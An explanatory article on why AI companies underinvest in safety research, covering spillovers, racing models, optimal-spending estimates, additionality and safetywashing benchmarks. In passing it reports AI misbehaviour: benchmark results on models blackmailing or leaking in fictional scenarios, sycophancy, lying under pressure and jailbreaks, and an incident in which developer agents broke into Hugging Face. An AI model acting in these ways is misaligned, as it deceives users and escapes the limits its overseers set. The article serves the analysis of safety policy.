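# Mechanisms for correcting underinvestment in AI safety research

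## Why companies pay for too little safety research

AI safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to do what its developers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained model) and evaluation (testing what a model can do and how it tends to behave). Universities, charities and government institutes do some of this work. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do much of the rest.

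According to a standard argument in economics, AI companies will spend less on safety research than would be best for society, because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay them for it. Even a company with a large safety budget can still spend too little by this standard. Governments, philanthropists and the companies themselves have proposed or tried several remedies. The test for each is its additionality, meaning the amount of safety research that would not have happened without it.

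### What counts as safety research

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides AI safety research into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems once they are in use, and preparing society for failures and misuse. Capability research is meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply.

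Both definitions depend on the purpose of the research, which outsiders cannot easily observe, and much work serves both purposes. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the model is then trained to give more of the kind they prefer. Researchers first developed the method for safety, but it also made chatbots more helpful. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, cite this case among others and see no clear boundary between the two kinds of research. Because of this overlap, a company can profit from the capability gains of some safety projects and needs less persuading to fund them. A public body that pays for safety may also be paying for a capability spillover, meaning progress in capabilities that results from work done as safety research.

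### Spillovers, capped losses and rivalry

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who do not pay. Clean air is one example, and scientific knowledge is close to being another. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI. The inputs to safety research are private goods, since a specialist who works for one laboratory is not available to another. But the findings, such as a better interpretability method or a way to make models more robust, tend to spread through the whole field, partly because AI researchers have long posted their papers and code publicly. The company that does the research pays the full cost but shares the benefit with its rivals and the public. Economists call the benefit to others a spillover. Each company therefore has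 a reason to wait for another to do the research, which may then go undone.

A company could keep its findings secret instead. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons to do so, including to deny competitors an advantage and to avoid showing attackers how to defeat a safeguard. Secrecy may increase the company's share of the benefit, but it reduces the total benefit because rivals' models don't become safer.

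Fixed research costs make the problem worse. Discovering a new method costs a company the same whether it serves one million customers or a hundred million, so when more companies divide a market, each has less revenue from which to recover that cost. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) strongly suspects, based on both spillovers and fixed costs, that exploratory safety research is undersupplied. His view calls for some caution because he works for an AI insurance company and argues for compulsory insurance against catastrophic harm, though he also calls public grants essential.

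Companies often do not have to pay for all the harm their models cause. If they did, they would want every finding that reduced what they owed, and spillovers would matter less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a system that lets someone create intimate images of a person without consent. The victim is not the developer's customer, so she cannot take her business elsewhere. She may be able to sue, but harms of this sort are hard to trace to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across the developer, the company that built an application on the model, and the user.

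Even a perfect court system could not make a company pay more than it has. Suppose that a company worth $100 billion has a one in a hundred chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the owners' expected loss is only $1 billion because they can lose no more than the company is worth. Research that removed the danger would be worth up to $10 billion to society but only up to $1 billion to the owners. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Trout reports that empirical studies in environmental law have found strong evidence of this effect.

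How far this argument applies to AI developers depends on the size of the disaster. Trout asked which companies could not pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. He judged from their mid-2025 finances that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay easily and that many of the start-ups could not. He was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have been able to raise the money from investors. He concluded, to his own surprise, that the cap on losses was not the industry's main problem. Anthropic's valuation has since risen, which supports his conclusion. He put it at about $60 billion, whereas *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported a valuation of $380 billion in February 2026. The premise that developers could not pay now looks weak for an accident costing tens of billions, at least for the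 largest developers, but it still holds for one costing trillions.

Trout's other doubt about the cap is harder to answer. The simple model assumes that owners care only about the assets they hold today, but founders also care about future profits and about things other than money. Trout doesn't think Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion in cash. He thinks competition is the stronger pressure.

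A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company", and that its safety work makes the commercial pressure harder to bear. Amodei has an interest in presenting his company as one that makes sacrifices, but start-ups that spend investors' money faster than they earn it do need to keep growing, and falling behind is a more immediate threat to them than a rare disaster.

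*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that fierce competition draws human and AI labour away from safety research and towards capabilities. Competition also leaves less time for safety research. Researchers use each generation of models to study safety, so if the next generation arrives twice as fast, they have half as long to learn from the current one.

Spillovers explain why companies underinvest in research in particular. The cap on their losses and pressure from rivals weaken their incentive to spend on safety of any kind, including an extra month of testing that produces no knowledge useful to others.

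### Reliable models sell

The main objection is that customers want safe products, so companies will fund safety work without being told to. This objection has considerable merit. "Businesses value trust and reliability," Amodei told Fortune in December 2025, in an interview about how Anthropic's safety work had helped make its models appealing to corporate buyers. Casper and colleagues describe worries about reliability and security as leading obstacles to the adoption of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Trout accepts the objection for hallucination, the tendency of language models to state invented claims as fact. He has no doubt that all the companies are working on the problem, because whichever one solved it would gain a large advantage.

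Companies also have reasons to invest in safety, since a good safety record attracts staff and customers, and some research helps them comply with regulation. In theory, competition can even push safety spending too high when products are close substitutes and companies win each other's customers by being safer. Results from formal market models are mixed. In the model in Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), companies that build on a language model generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the language model's provider may invest too little.

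Market pressure works best against failures that customers notice and suffer themselves. If a chatbot invents a refund policy, the business that deployed it soon finds out and can change supplier. But no buyer can tell whether a model's chance of contributing to a catastrophe is one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, and most of the damage would fall on other people. Some safety measures also make the product worse. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that limiting certain capabilities can hinder commercial aims: strong coding ability is valuable to honest customers but can also help someone mount a cyberattack.

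Companies' published research only partly fits this picture. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 31 papers, dealt with improving human feedback, which is close to ordinary product development. Only two dealt with "safety by design", which means building systems that are safe from the outset, for instance with formal proofs about their behavior. But 19 papers were on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to translate a model's internal workings into concepts people can understand. This is basic research that the companies gave away, and a simple account of their incentives would not lead one to expect so much of it. The values of founders and employees may be part of the explanation. The count leaves out unpublished work and describes an earlier stage of the field, so it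 is limited evidence on its own.

The argument that companies underinvest in safety research is strongest for work that is exploratory, publishable and long-term. Nobody can predict which products, if any, will benefit from exploratory work. Rivals can use published results without having funded the research. A ten-year project has little to offer a company whose investors want growth this year. The argument is weakest for research on everyday reliability, where a remedy risks funding work that companies would have done anyway.

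### Four remedies for one project

Take an invented project that costs $50 million and is worth $500 million to society. The company that could carry it out would receive 8 percent of that value, or $40 million, through better products and fewer accidents of its own. It would lose $10 million, so it turns the project down, and society forgoes a net gain of $450 million. (The $500 million assumes that developers put the results to use. That is not a given: Casper and colleagues note that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.)

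Four kinds of remedy could change the company's decision: public research funding, prizes and advance market commitments, required safety shares, and voluntary pledges.

Public research funding is government money for research, provided through grants or public institutes. A grant of more than $10 million would reduce the company's own cost to less than the $40 million the project is worth to it, making the project worth doing. The government could also pay a university the full $50 million, so that the project wouldn't depend on the company's return. However, the government may misjudge that return. If the company stood to gain 12 percent of the project's social value, or $60 million, it would have funded the project without help, and the grant could replace the company's own money, an effect known as crowding out.

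A company receives a prize only if its project succeeds. Suppose the project has a one in four chance of working, and the company's $40 million return is already an average over success and failure. The prize must then exceed $40 million, because a one in four chance of winning $40 million is worth $10 million on average, which only covers the shortfall. The company must also find the $50 million cost beforehand, and the prize must be larger still if a rival might win first. An advance market commitment also rewards only success. It is a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, or to top up its price, if it meets a stated specification.

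A required safety share is the minimum fraction of its spending or compute that a developer must by law devote to safety research. (Compute is the computing capacity used to train, study and run AI models.) If a safety project costs $50 million and would lose the company $10 million, the company can still refuse it, but must then spend the $50 million on something else that qualifies. It will choose whatever loses least. If a reliability project that earns $60 million also qualifies, the company will count that one first, although it would have funded it anyway. Counting already planned work as safety research to meet a target is called relabelling. The rule starts to produce new research only when the company has run out of profitable work that counts.

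With a voluntary pledge, the company publicly promises to spend a certain sum or share on safety. It accepts the $10 million loss in return for goodwill, which may bring easier recruitment, more trusting customers or a friendlier hearing from regulators. The company gains much of that goodwill when it announces the pledge, but spends the money later. It then has reason to keep its promise only if breaking it would lose the company more than $10 million. If outsiders cannot see where the money went, the company may lose almost nothing by breaking the promise.

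Economists also distinguish push funding, which is paid before the result, from pull funding, which is paid only for a result. Grants are push funding, while prizes and advance market commitments are pull funding. With push funding, the funder carries the risk of failure and has to choose the right researchers, but can leave them free to follow whatever they find. With pull funding, the researchers carry the risk, so they need their own money or a backer, which favours large companies over university groups. The funder doesn't have to guess who will succeed, but must describe success precisely enough to recognise it later. That is feasible for a tool that must detect a known kind of attack at a stated rate, but much harder for exploratory research, because nobody can specify a discovery whose form they cannot foresee. Required shares and pledges fall outside the distinction because the company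 is spending its own money.

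## Whether companies underinvest, and by how much

Whether a company underinvests in safety research depends on the standard used. The social standard is the amount that would be best for everyone, including people who never buy the company's products. The joint-profit standard is the amount that would earn AI companies the most as a group, if they could agree on it. Under a cruder standard, the capability comparison, a company underinvests if it spends less on safety research than on capability research.

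The hypothetical $50 million project from the last section was worth $500 million to society and $40 million to the company that could carry it out. Suppose its findings would also be worth $30 million to rival developers. The industry would then gain $70 million from a $50 million project, so turning it down would be a mistake even if only the companies' interests counted, and they could in principle fix it by sharing the cost. If the rivals stood to gain only $5 million, the industry's total gain would be $45 million, and no cost-sharing deal could make the project profitable, even though it would still be worth far more to society than it cost.

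Comparing safety spending with capability spending can give a different answer from both of the other standards. If a company spends $9 billion on capabilities and $1 billion on safety, but only $800 million of worthwhile safety projects exist, it is wasting $200 million on safety despite the nine-to-one ratio. If $15 billion of worthwhile projects exist, it would still spend too little after raising its safety budget to match its $9 billion capability budget. The ratio also improves when the company cuts its capability budget, even if it does no new safety research. The comparison is attractive because it requires only two totals, whereas the other standards require an estimate of what the research is worth.

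### Competition to sell a safe product

Tsoy gives the clearest case of companies spending more on safety than their joint interest would justify. In his model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model. Each firm then bargains with the provider over its fee, adds safety training of its own, and competes with the other firms for customers. An accident harms the firm that deployed the chatbot, through lost reputation or fines, but does not directly harm the provider. More training data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

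A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more, and some of those sales come from its rivals. The firm counts them as a gain, but for the industry they cancel out. Each firm therefore invests more than would maximise the industry's profit. Tsoy's formulas show by how much the incentives differ. If there are m firms, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how similar their products are, a firm's incentive to invest is larger than the industry's by a factor of

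(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ).

With five firms and γ at 0.5, the firms' factor is about 2.3. The factor for market welfare, which adds consumers' gains to the industry's profit, is 2.5. The firms therefore invest more than the joint-profit standard and slightly less than the market-welfare standard. If γ rises to 0.7, meaning customers can switch more easily, the firms' factor becomes about 3.2 and the welfare factor 2.9, so the firms invest more than either standard. These comparisons hold the provider's own investment constant. Market welfare is narrower than the social standard because Tsoy's main measure of it leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers.

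The provider's safety training improves the model for every firm, but the provider recovers only part of the benefit through fees. Together, the firms would be willing to pay for more safety training, but each negotiates alone. Competition for customers partly offsets this, because it makes firms value a safer model more and pay more for it. Tsoy therefore concludes only that the provider may invest too little.

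The result that firms overinvest probably offers little reassurance about safety research. The investment Tsoy models is mostly extra training against faults such as toxic language or unqualified advice, and Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk. The result also concerns work without spillovers, since a firm's own training helps nobody else. Published safety research is more like the provider's investment, which benefits many firms at once, and in the model the provider may invest too little.

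### Companies in a race

In other models, firms race to build the most capable system. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending more on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays the firm's arrival at AGI and makes it less likely to get there first.

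When the same total resources are split among more firms, more of the total goes to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. The paper also finds that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an account published by her school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a firm that stayed out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Companies in this position underinvest in safety by the joint-profit standard as well as the social one, and they could sensibly support a rule that bound them all.

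Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When the number of firms is below the critical number, it can also reduce the risk, because firms put some of the extra money into safety. Above that number, it increases the risk. A growing safety budget is therefore weak evidence that a company is becoming more careful, since its spending on speed may be growing too.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the pressure to race. He models the period between the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose what share of their compute to spend on capability research. Safety research gets 5 percent, and the rest is used to serve customers. Reaching the more advanced AI sooner brings profits forward and improves a developer's odds of winning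 a commercial prize, but moving faster raises the chance of a catastrophe that wipes out all three.

Gan works out how much danger a month's delay must remove before a developer will accept it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, which for small risks is close to the probability of catastrophe. If the developers decide together, the delay costs them only a month's discounting, which he sets at 0.25 percent. A delay that lowers the hazard by more than 0.25 percentage points is then worth having. A developer deciding alone will hold out for

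Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize as a share of everything the industry has at stake. The first term is three times the discount rate, or 0.75 percent, because a developer ignores the two thirds of the expected loss that falls on its rivals. The second term reflects the developer's fear of losing the prize and comes to 7.5 percent when κ is 0.075 and π is one half. The developer therefore demands about 8.3 percentage points of safety for a month's delay, 33 times what the group would accept.

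In this scenario the race lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The pace that maximises the developers' joint payoff would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chooses κ so that the three developers put half of their compute into capability research. The speed of the race is therefore an input to the model, and these figures are not forecasts. The calculation does show that discounting and the disregard for rivals' losses are too weak to explain a race that fast, so competition for the prize must explain most of its speed.

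Gan also assumes the size of the safety budget. Revenue from customers does not enter the developers' payoff, so if they could choose their safety share freely, they would move customers' compute into safety. The model therefore can't be used to judge whether real developers choose too small a share. It is more useful for showing that comparing safety research with capability research can mislead. Safety research gets 5 percent of compute both in the race and at the joint-profit pace. In the race, capability research gets ten times as much compute as safety research. At the joint-profit pace, capability research falls to 0.06 percent of compute, so safety research gets more than 80 times as much. The danger is lower at that pace mainly because safety researchers have 51 more months to learn before the most capable systems arrive. When Gan instead raises every developer's safety share to 25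 percent and lets the race continue, the developers put all their remaining compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54 percent.

The racing models differ on whether one company could profit by holding back. According to UChicago Harris, if a company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's model, when one of three developers holds back slightly, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer would keep without it. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. His baseline sets the prize at exactly three times that amount, and I know of no measurement that would show whether the real prize is larger or smaller.

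### How much society should pay

None of these models produces a dollar figure for the social standard. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, attempts one with the method governments use to judge road safety or pollution rules. US agencies value an average American's life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than annual US economic output per person (about $85,000).

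To turn this into a budget, Jones needs to know how much of the risk the money would remove. He finds that at the best level of spending

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Jones suggests cautious values of 1 percent for the risk, δ, and 180 years of consumption for the value of a person's remaining life, v. Jones also suggests a cautious 0.01 for the effectiveness of spending, η, which is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Multiplying the three values gives 1.8 percent, so the share of income that society should spend on reducing the risk, s, is nearly 2 percent.

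That is only a rough guide, because both the risk and the effectiveness of spending change as more money is spent. In the full model, there is a 1 percent chance of extinction at the end of a ten-year period if nobody spends anything. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. With these inputs, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

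The best share of GDP to spend depends heavily on the size of the original risk. If the risk is 2 percent and everything else stays the same, the best share rises to 23.2 percent. It is 8.3 percent if the risk is 0.5 percent, and zero if the risk is 0.1 percent, because even the first dollar would then buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. Solving Jones's condition with his other baseline values gives a cut-off of about 0.24 percent, below which the best share is zero. Two people who accept all of his economics can therefore still disagree about whether to spend nearly a sixth of GDP or nothing, if one puts the risk at 1 percent and the other at 0.1 percent.

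Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs and zero in about one third. These proportions depend on the ranges he chose, such as a risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent, so they are not the odds that society ought to spend the money. Jones counts only people alive today in all of these figures. Adding one future generation of the same size raises the baseline from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP.

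The weakest input is the effectiveness of spending, because nobody has observed how much spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk of extinction. If it would remove only 20 percent of the removable risk, the best share drops to 7.2 percent of GDP, because the money achieves less. If it would remove 80 percent, the best share is 12.5 percent, also below the baseline, because a smaller budget would remove most of that risk. Jones told Gilson (2026), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

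His estimate is also for a whole society and for anything that lowers the risk, which could include slowing AI down, so it is not a target for company laboratories. Safety researchers might run out of useful projects long before they had spent 1 percent of GDP, and the rest would have to go to something else. Still, the calculation gives good support to the weaker claim that society should be willing to pay for far more safety work than any company could justify to its shareholders, if the risk is near 1 percent and money can reduce it at anything like the assumed rate.

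*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing two futures. In the first, transformative AI brings great wealth but might kill everyone. In the second, the wealth is certain, but people permanently give up part of their annual consumption. Even if the risk is about 1 percent, the low end of the expert opinion considered in the paper, a planner acting for society would give up at least 10 percent of consumption to eliminate it. This sacrifice is the most that complete safety would be worth, not a recommended research budget, because research might remove only part of the risk or might cost much less.

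Growiec and Prettner nevertheless call underinvestment in safety and alignment research "colossal". They compare their 10 percent, a share of consumption, with a 2024 estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety. Because the two figures are shares of different things, the gap between them has no clear meaning. Even if safety papers rose to 10 percent of AI publications, society would still spend far less than 10 percent of its consumption on safety.

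### Why the quoted ratios differ so much

The estimate of 1 to 3 percent means that for every paper on safety there are between 32 and 99 other papers on AI. It is a useful sign of where researchers direct their attention but a poor measure of spending, because a short theoretical paper counts the same as an experiment that used thousands of chips, and research that a company does not publish is not counted at all. The definition of safety matters just as much. Classifying work on human feedback as ordinary product development would cut the company safety output that Delaney and colleagues counted by nearly two fifths.

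Ratios of spending have the same problem on the capability side. Gan assumes that a racing developer puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. That is ten times as much for capability research as for safety, or nineteen times as much if serving customers is included. A count of staff might give a third figure, because some kinds of research use far more compute per person than others. Including the cost of data centres can also make the ratio swing sharply while the work inside them stays much the same, because a company may pay for a building in one year and use it for many.

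It is hard to tell from company accounts how much companies spend on AI safety research. US accounting rules require a company to disclose its total research and development expense, but not to divide that total between safety and capabilities. The cost of a safety project is usually spread over salaries, computing and payments to contractors. Outsiders have to estimate safety spending, perhaps by multiplying the number of people on safety teams by a typical salary. That method omits the compute those people use and any safety work done by other teams.

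The largest ratios usually compare actual spending with an ideal. The pseudonymous forum author Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, claims a gap of more than three orders of magnitude (a factor of 1,000). The post, written with help from AI, reads Jones as concluding that the United States should spend between 1 and 8 percent of GDP a year, which it converts to between $290 billion and $1.5 trillion. If 1 percent of GDP is $290 billion, the upper figure should be about $2.3 trillion. The range also combines two different kinds of result, since 1 percent is a level that Jones considers justified in most of his scenarios and 8 percent is the average over his simulations.

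If ideal spending is $290 billion a year, a thousandfold gap would mean that actual spending was under $290 million. If the ideal is $1.5 trillion, it would mean that actual spending was under $1.5 billion. Resolution received a philanthropic grant of $160 million in July 2026, which is more than half of $290 million. At a rate of 1 percent of US GDP a year, the country would spend that grant in about five hours. If Jones's inputs are right, the gap would be enormous even if the estimate of current spending were far off. But if the risk is below his cut-off, the ideal is zero and there is no gap, so the ratio depends far more on beliefs about the danger than on how much companies spend.

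## When extra money yields extra safety

The additionality of a measure can be much smaller than the sum spent on it. Suppose a company plans to spend $50 million on safety research next year. The government then gives it $20 million for the same purpose, and the company's total safety spending comes to $58 million. The additionality is $8 million, because the company used the other $12 million to replace its own money. Nobody can observe what the company would have spent without the grant, so additionality has to be estimated by comparison, for instance with similar companies that received no grant.

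A funded project can fail to add safety in four ways. Crowding out and relabelling work that was already planned both reduce the amount of new research the money produces. Capability spillover and faster deployment can cancel the benefit of research even when all of it is new. Faster deployment means a company releases a system sooner, or builds a more powerful one, because the research makes doing so seem safe enough.

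### Work that companies would have done anyway

Crowding out is most likely when the research helps to sell the product. For example, companies already have strong reasons to fix hallucination. If a government paid a university to find a better remedy, companies could adopt it and move their own hallucination researchers to product features. The university project would then replace company research rather than add to it.

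The loss may be only partial. A company might move those researchers to another safety problem, and a published remedy also reaches developers that could not have afforded the research. A funder can avoid much of the loss by choosing exploratory work that no company would pay for. Economists have studied how much private money grants displace in practice, though in other fields.

BBQ, a test for social bias, shows how relabelling could work. Some of its questions are ambiguous because the text doesn't say which of two people did something, and a biased model picks the one who fits a stereotype. In others the text gives the answer, so a model mostly needs to read well. BBQ's creators included these unambiguous questions only for comparison. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) criticises developers, including Google DeepMind, for reporting scores on the unambiguous questions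 as a measure of safety. More capable models tend to do better on these questions, with or without safety work. A developer with a safety spending target could similarly count part of the cost of building a better model as safety spending. Ren and colleagues also think researchers have an incentive to present capability work as safety research when they apply for grants.

A funder could require companies to publish whatever they count as safety research, so that outsiders can judge it. The funder could also give credit only for results that general progress in AI would not have produced. It would then need to know which measures of safety improve anyway as models become more capable.

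### Safety scores that rise with capability

To investigate this, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, standard tests of skills such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common-sense reasoning. They combined each model's results into one capability score, using the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models (the first principal component). This score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the results.

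They then ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means that the rankings are identical, zero means that they are unrelated, and minus 100 percent means that they are reversed, with the most capable model the least safe. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure is hard to distinguish from another capability test. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 percent as low.

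| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 78% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks written by people | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −67% |
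| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they studied closely followed capability or training compute. More capable models knew more about ethics, for example, but they were also more sycophantic. They call presenting capability gains as progress in safety "safetywashing".

A property with a high correlation can still be important, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is safer in some respects. But the score would probably have risen anyway, so a rising score is poor evidence of additionality. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing one fixed model with and without a technique, but Ren and colleagues warn that later work often drops such controls. Their example is the Brier score, which is meant to measure how well a model's stated confidence matches its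 results. It can be useful for comparing techniques on one model, but across different language models its correlation with plain accuracy is 95.5 percent. A measure that isolates the match between confidence and results has a correlation of only 20.1 percent.

Later studies also give mixed results. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by testing whether models will state falsehoods under pressure. Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with accuracy (87.3%) and negatively with honesty (−59.9%). But in *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, more capable models were generally safer, although capability alone did not make them reliably safe.

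Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Scores on two standard knowledge tests had correlations of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When they added newer models, the last two correlations moved to −0.16 and 0.34, although the changes could be due to chance. Small samples can mislead, since an apparent trade-off between two of the safety benchmarks among seven models disappeared when they looked at 18.

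The scoring rule matters as well. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks, a model must pick out unsafe behaviour in records of what AI agents did. A model that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 on the main measure, higher than five of the 21 real models. A funder who paid for high scores on that measure could therefore pay for a model that cannot tell safe behaviour from unsafe.

### How developers respond to safer systems

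Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. Ren and colleagues argue that much of it has turned into methods for improving models' scores in mathematics and question answering, which is a capability spillover. Public money for oversight research may therefore also help pay for more powerful models.

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, suggests a partial reply. A developer that takes the dangers seriously but fears being overtaken may use a capability gain to give itself more time for safety. Redwood adds that the effect is weaker in practice because capability advances spread between companies. The reply is weakest for published research, which rivals can use immediately.

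Reinforcement learning from human feedback may have sped up deployment. It makes models more reliable, and *Notes on risk compensation* raises the possibility that this made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. Risk compensation means taking more risks because something has become safer. In the best-known example, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

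The essay shows how this could happen even with only one AI company. People outside the company do an amount of safety work, S, and the company then chooses how capable a system to deploy, C. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so it rises with safety work and falls with capability. If there is no catastrophe, the outcome is worth C + k to the company, where k is the value of a world without AI. A catastrophe is worth zero. The company does best by choosing

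C = S − k.

Let k be 10. With 20 units of safety work, the company chooses a capability of 10, and the chance of survival is 61 percent. With 40 units, it chooses to triple its capability to 30, accepting a fall in the chance of survival to 47 percent.

Safety work should be judged by its effect after companies have adjusted their plans, because a technique that would make today's model safer might lead a company to build a more dangerous one later. The company might also respond by doing less safety work of its own, which is known as crowding out.

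However, the example assumes that the company can always gain from more capability, which need not be true. The first aeroplanes were so dangerous that few people would use them, and making them safer led to more flights and more crashes. But once flying was common, airlines and passengers had little to gain from flying more recklessly, so further safety work greatly reduced the risk per flight. If capability above 10 were worth nothing to the company in the example, doubling the safety work would raise the chance of survival from 61 to 78 percent. This objection is more convincing for a mature product, such as a translation tool, than for a frontier developer's newest model.

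Companies also take time to adjust. If safety researchers finish their work after a company has settled its plans, the work makes the planned system safer. Even if the company changes its plans and the chance of survival falls, it may not be worse off by its own standards, because it could have kept its old plans and enjoyed the extra safety. If it valued the benefits and dangers as society does, society would be better off too. The adjustment is more worrying when the company gets most of the benefit of greater capability while other people bear much of the danger.

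Redwood makes a related distinction between developers that want to reduce danger and those that act under pressure from regulators, the public or their own staff. The first kind will adopt the techniques that provide the most safety for their cost, so making a technique cheaper helps. The second kind will choose whatever satisfies the people pressuring them, and may ignore a better technique that those people do not understand. In that case, funders may do better to support safety measures that outsiders can check.

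Another version of the argument is that visible failures can push companies and governments to take more care. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Research that prevents minor incidents may remove some of this pressure. But relying on accidents is a poor plan if the first serious one could be catastrophic, and accidents may not lead to good precautions anyway. The argument also doesn't apply to research that leaves the number of visible incidents unchanged, such as work on verifying international agreements.

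### Cheaper compute in a race

When several developers compete, each one's response also depends on its rivals. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. Higher performance improves a developer's chance of winning a prize. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, which costs all of them. Two equations describe what the compute achieves:

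performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α × (performance)^(−θ)

Safety is the developer's odds of not causing a disaster, so a value of 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90 percent chance. A and B measure how productive the developer is. If a developer uses 1 percent more compute for safety, its odds improve by about α percent. If it uses 1 percent more for performance, its odds worsen by about θ × β percent, because a more powerful system is harder to make safe.

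Cheaper compute leads developers to buy more for both purposes, so its overall effect depends on which of these responses is larger. If the developers are identical, dearer compute makes a disaster less likely only when θ × β is greater than α. In other words, spending on performance must harm safety more than spending on safety helps it. (The paper's introduction gives the condition the other way round, but the equations support this version.)

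Suppose that α and β are both 0.5, and that two identical developers each start with nine-to-one odds of avoiding a disaster. The chance that at least one causes a disaster is then 19 percent. Compute then becomes so cheap that each developer uses 16 times as much for safety and 16 times as much for performance. The extra safety compute multiplies the odds by four, and performance also rises fourfold.

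If θ is 0.5, the higher performance divides the odds by two. Each developer ends up with odds of 18 to one, and the chance of disaster falls to 10 percent. If θ is 1.5, the higher performance divides the odds by eight. Each developer's odds worsen to 4.5 to one, and the chance of disaster rises to 33 percent. These figures assume that developers keep splitting their compute in the same proportions. In the full model they can change the proportions, but the threshold in the numerical solutions is still a θ of 1.

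A general compute subsidy could therefore make AI safer or more dangerous. Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier systems, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that there is far less evidence on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does. Restricting the subsidy to safety research would not fully solve the problem, because a company could run its planned safety experiments on the subsidised chips and use its own chips for performance. The subsidy would then crowd out the company's own spending on safety.

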